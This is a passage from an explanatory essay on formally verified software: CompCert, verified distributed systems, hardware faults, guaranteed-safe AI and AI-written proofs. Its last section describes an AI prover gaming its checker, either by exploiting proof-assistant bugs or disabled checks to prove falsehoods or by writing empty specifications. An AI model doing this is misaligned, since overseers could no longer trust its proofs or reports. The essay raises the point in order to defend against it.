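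In the proved part, Yang and colleagues found none of the optimisation errors that they had found in every other compiler. In six years of processor time, they also found no case of the early 2011 development version generating wrong code. Errors could still have remained, since Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) note that Csmith eventually almost stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM too, while other methods still found many. The comparison with other compilers is more convincing than the clean result alone, because the same tool was finding plenty of errors in the corresponding parts of those compilers.

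Comparing compilers' outputs resembles N-version programming, in which Knight and Leveson had found shared failures, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They suspect this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. However, their method would have missed an error common to all the compilers.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined what users of CompCert must still trust despite its proof. The proof assistant, then called Coq and now Rocq, has had about one critical bug a year. Another program translates the verified code into the language it runs in, and that translation is unproved. Axioms are a further risk. If someone declares a non-negative whole number as an axiom and mistypes the condition "less than 10" as "less than 0", the proof assistant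 can prove anything. Monniaux and Boulmé found no such mistake in CompCert, and they know of no bug in the translation step that made CompCert produce wrong code.

The bugs that did appear were more mundane. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions one rarely used instruction that CompCert printed in the wrong order, and two others whose formal descriptions left out the fact that they overwrite certain registers.

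CompCert is now used where errors could cause serious harm. The CompCert project released version 3.17 in February 2026 and announced in March that the compiler had qualified for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, the makers of critical avionics software could count the use of a compiler as evidence towards certification. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes CompCert's use in nuclear safety systems, where engineers strictly avoid the compiler's unproved extensions.

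### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

The most detailed count of problems that proofs leave uncovered comes from research on distributed systems, in which several servers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on its contents. A wholesaler might use such a system to store the seven copies of the delivery file. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

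| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool treated a crash of the prover as a successful proof |
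| Protocols for reaching agreement | 0 | None found in more than eight months |

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive because these protocols are notoriously difficult to program. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems do much more and have many more users. The study also concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have missed bugs elsewhere.

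Many of the 11 connecting-code bugs came from wrong assumptions about ordinary components. Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a complete message, but it could return part of one. Chapar's developers assumed that the network would deliver every message exactly once, but they used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. One Verdi failure occurred in code generated from the verified program. The proof didn't cover memory use, and the code ran out of working memory and crashed if a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

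The specification bugs didn't make the current programs fail, but they would have let faulty programs pass verification. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed. For the delivery program, the equivalent would be a proof that every payment is authorised, when the bank may still carry out a payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't count it as a bug. Their program met its specification, but it could still have misled a user who expected more from it.

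Fonseca and colleagues turned this experiment into a test that anyone can apply to a proof. They deliberately break the program and check whether verification fails. If it still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover whatever they broke.

For example, suppose someone deletes the line in the payment component that refuses amounts below 1. The planner can then request a payment of minus a million pence, which raises the balance to 1,050,000 and lowers recorded spending to minus 1,000,000. The balance is still not negative and the two numbers still add up to 50,000, so the proof that recorded spending never exceeds £500 holds. But if the bank ignores negative payments, the planner can now send out £10,500. The wholesaler needs a stronger specification, such as one that also requires that the balance never rises.

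### How hardware brings chance back

A proof about a program describes how it runs on an ideal machine. If a cosmic ray changes the memory of a real machine, as the seL4 Foundation acknowledges, the proof's predictions no longer apply. Suppose the payment component stores its balance as a 32-bit number. One flipped bit can turn 50,000 pence into 115,536, and the component will then let the planner spend £1,155.36, even though it checks every request correctly.

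Redundancy makes the real machine more likely to match the ideal one, and a designer can include the redundancy in the proof. Suppose the component keeps three copies of the balance, takes a vote before each request and repairs any copy that differs. The designer can then try to prove that spending stays within £500 as long as bit flips affect at most one copy between repairs. This statement covers every pattern of flips within that limit, however unlikely.

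At the earlier rate of one flip per million bits between repairs, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 32 × 3 × 10⁻¹², or 10⁻¹⁰, per interval. Over a billion intervals, that adds up to about 9%. With seven copies, the total falls to about 10⁻¹². If the proof's other assumptions hold, the chance of overspending is no higher than the chance of exceeding the limit.

The figure of 10⁻¹² still assumes that flips are independent, and it does not account for processors that silently compare two numbers wrongly. Heiser also mentions Rowhammer, an effect in which a program that reads one part of a memory chip heavily, in the right pattern, disturbs another part. The proof about the payment component did not need to cover what the planner does internally, but on a chip with this weakness, the planner's choice of calculations could change the balance. The wholesaler would do better to run the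 payment component on a separate machine than to add more copies on the same chip.

### Guarantees about the world outside the computer

Yudkowsky didn't expect proof to remove every risk. His 2008 chapter comparing AI to chip design distinguishes technical failure, where a system doesn't work as its builders think, from philosophical failure, where they build the wrong thing. Proof can reduce technical failures and stop their risk from accumulating over many rewrites, but it can't show that a goal was worth preserving.

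Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees that reach further, to an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

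The guarantee can be a proof for all inputs, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computing power.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone aren't enough for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results are also reliable only if future conditions resemble those of the test. A self-driving car might pass a million miles of trials and become less safe once other drivers learn they can push in front of it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. Better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

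The main objection is that nobody has an adequate formal model of the world. A model of the payment component needs only a few numbers. To prove that late deliveries never harm a patient, the wholesaler would need a model of traffic, pharmacists, illnesses and what people do when their medicine doesn't arrive. The bugs in verified software strengthen this objection. CompCert's developers left a limit out of their model of a processor, and Verdi's developers misunderstood how an operating system delivers messages. People designed and documented both the processor and the operating system, so these should be easier to model than a patient.

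A calculated risk of one in a billion also means little if there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something that matters.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate much of this. They agree that harm and causation are hard to define formally in general, and suggest definitions for particular settings. They would use several models, or a probability distribution over models, and would allow for uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. They also want models to be cautious, where feasible, by including more possibilities than can really occur. For example, the wholesaler needn't predict traffic. If the model allows any journey to take up to three hours, a plan in which every van leaves by 8:00 and goes straight to one pharmacy meets the 11:00 deadline as long as no journey takes longer than that.

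This is a good answer when a generous limit is available and affordable. But the plan needs a van for every pharmacy, and a flood that closes a bridge for two days would still make it fail. The more possibilities the model includes, the fewer useful actions the verifier can approve. Dalrymple and colleagues are right that testing also depends on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets other people look for what is missing. That makes the approach promising for systems with a narrow job, but it doesn't yet answer the objection for an AI system that may do almost anything.

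The advances of 2025 and 2026 all use precise models of a limited part of a system. Wu and colleagues' error budget covers only a chosen score, and Ray's enforceable rules cover only what a component can prevent by blocking actions. The new seL4 proofs and CompCert's qualification for aircraft provide firmer foundations for such components. In a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that every component may behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable.

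### When AI writes the proofs

AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs, which could save much of the human labour. Heiser thinks that the labour behind seL4 makes sense only for software that many people will reuse. The effort also grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. Nobody would do that much work to verify a planner that lasts one night, but if an AI system can write the proof in an hour, the delivery program could supply a new proof with every rewrite.

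The wholesaler wouldn't have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. Coq already works this way. Its automated proof-writing tools can use any method, including calls to outside programs, because a small kernel checks the finished proof. Monniaux and Boulmé explain that users therefore don't have to trust these tools. A language model can write the proofs instead, and users wouldn't have to trust it either.

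But the checker itself then matters more. Monniaux and Boulmé aren't very worried about bugs in Coq, because CompCert's designers wouldn't exploit one deliberately and are very unlikely to do so by accident. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI system trained to get proofs accepted, since it could earn reward by exploiting a bug that lets it prove anything. It could also exploit options that turn off some of Coq's checks, since with one of these checks off, a few lines are enough to prove a falsehood. The wholesaler should fix the permitted axioms and settings in advance, and run each proof through a second checker written by other people. Fonseca and colleagues add the simple precaution of occasionally giving the tools a false statement to make sure they reject it.

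Making proofs easier to produce doesn't settle what they should prove. An AI system could prove overnight that a planner meets the 11:00 deadline, but if the specification measures lateness in whole hours, a van that arrives at 11:59 would still count as on time. One of the bugs in Chapar was a test that could never fail, because it checked a condition the program had already established. An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof could easily produce a similarly empty statement, and the checker would accept the proof.

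AI can also help by breaking programs in thousands of ways and reporting which broken versions still pass, but somebody has to decide which of those are unacceptable. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who didn't write a specification write its tests. If one language model writes the specification and another writes the tests, they may well overlook the same cases, so the wholesaler should also ask the pharmacists what they mean by "late".
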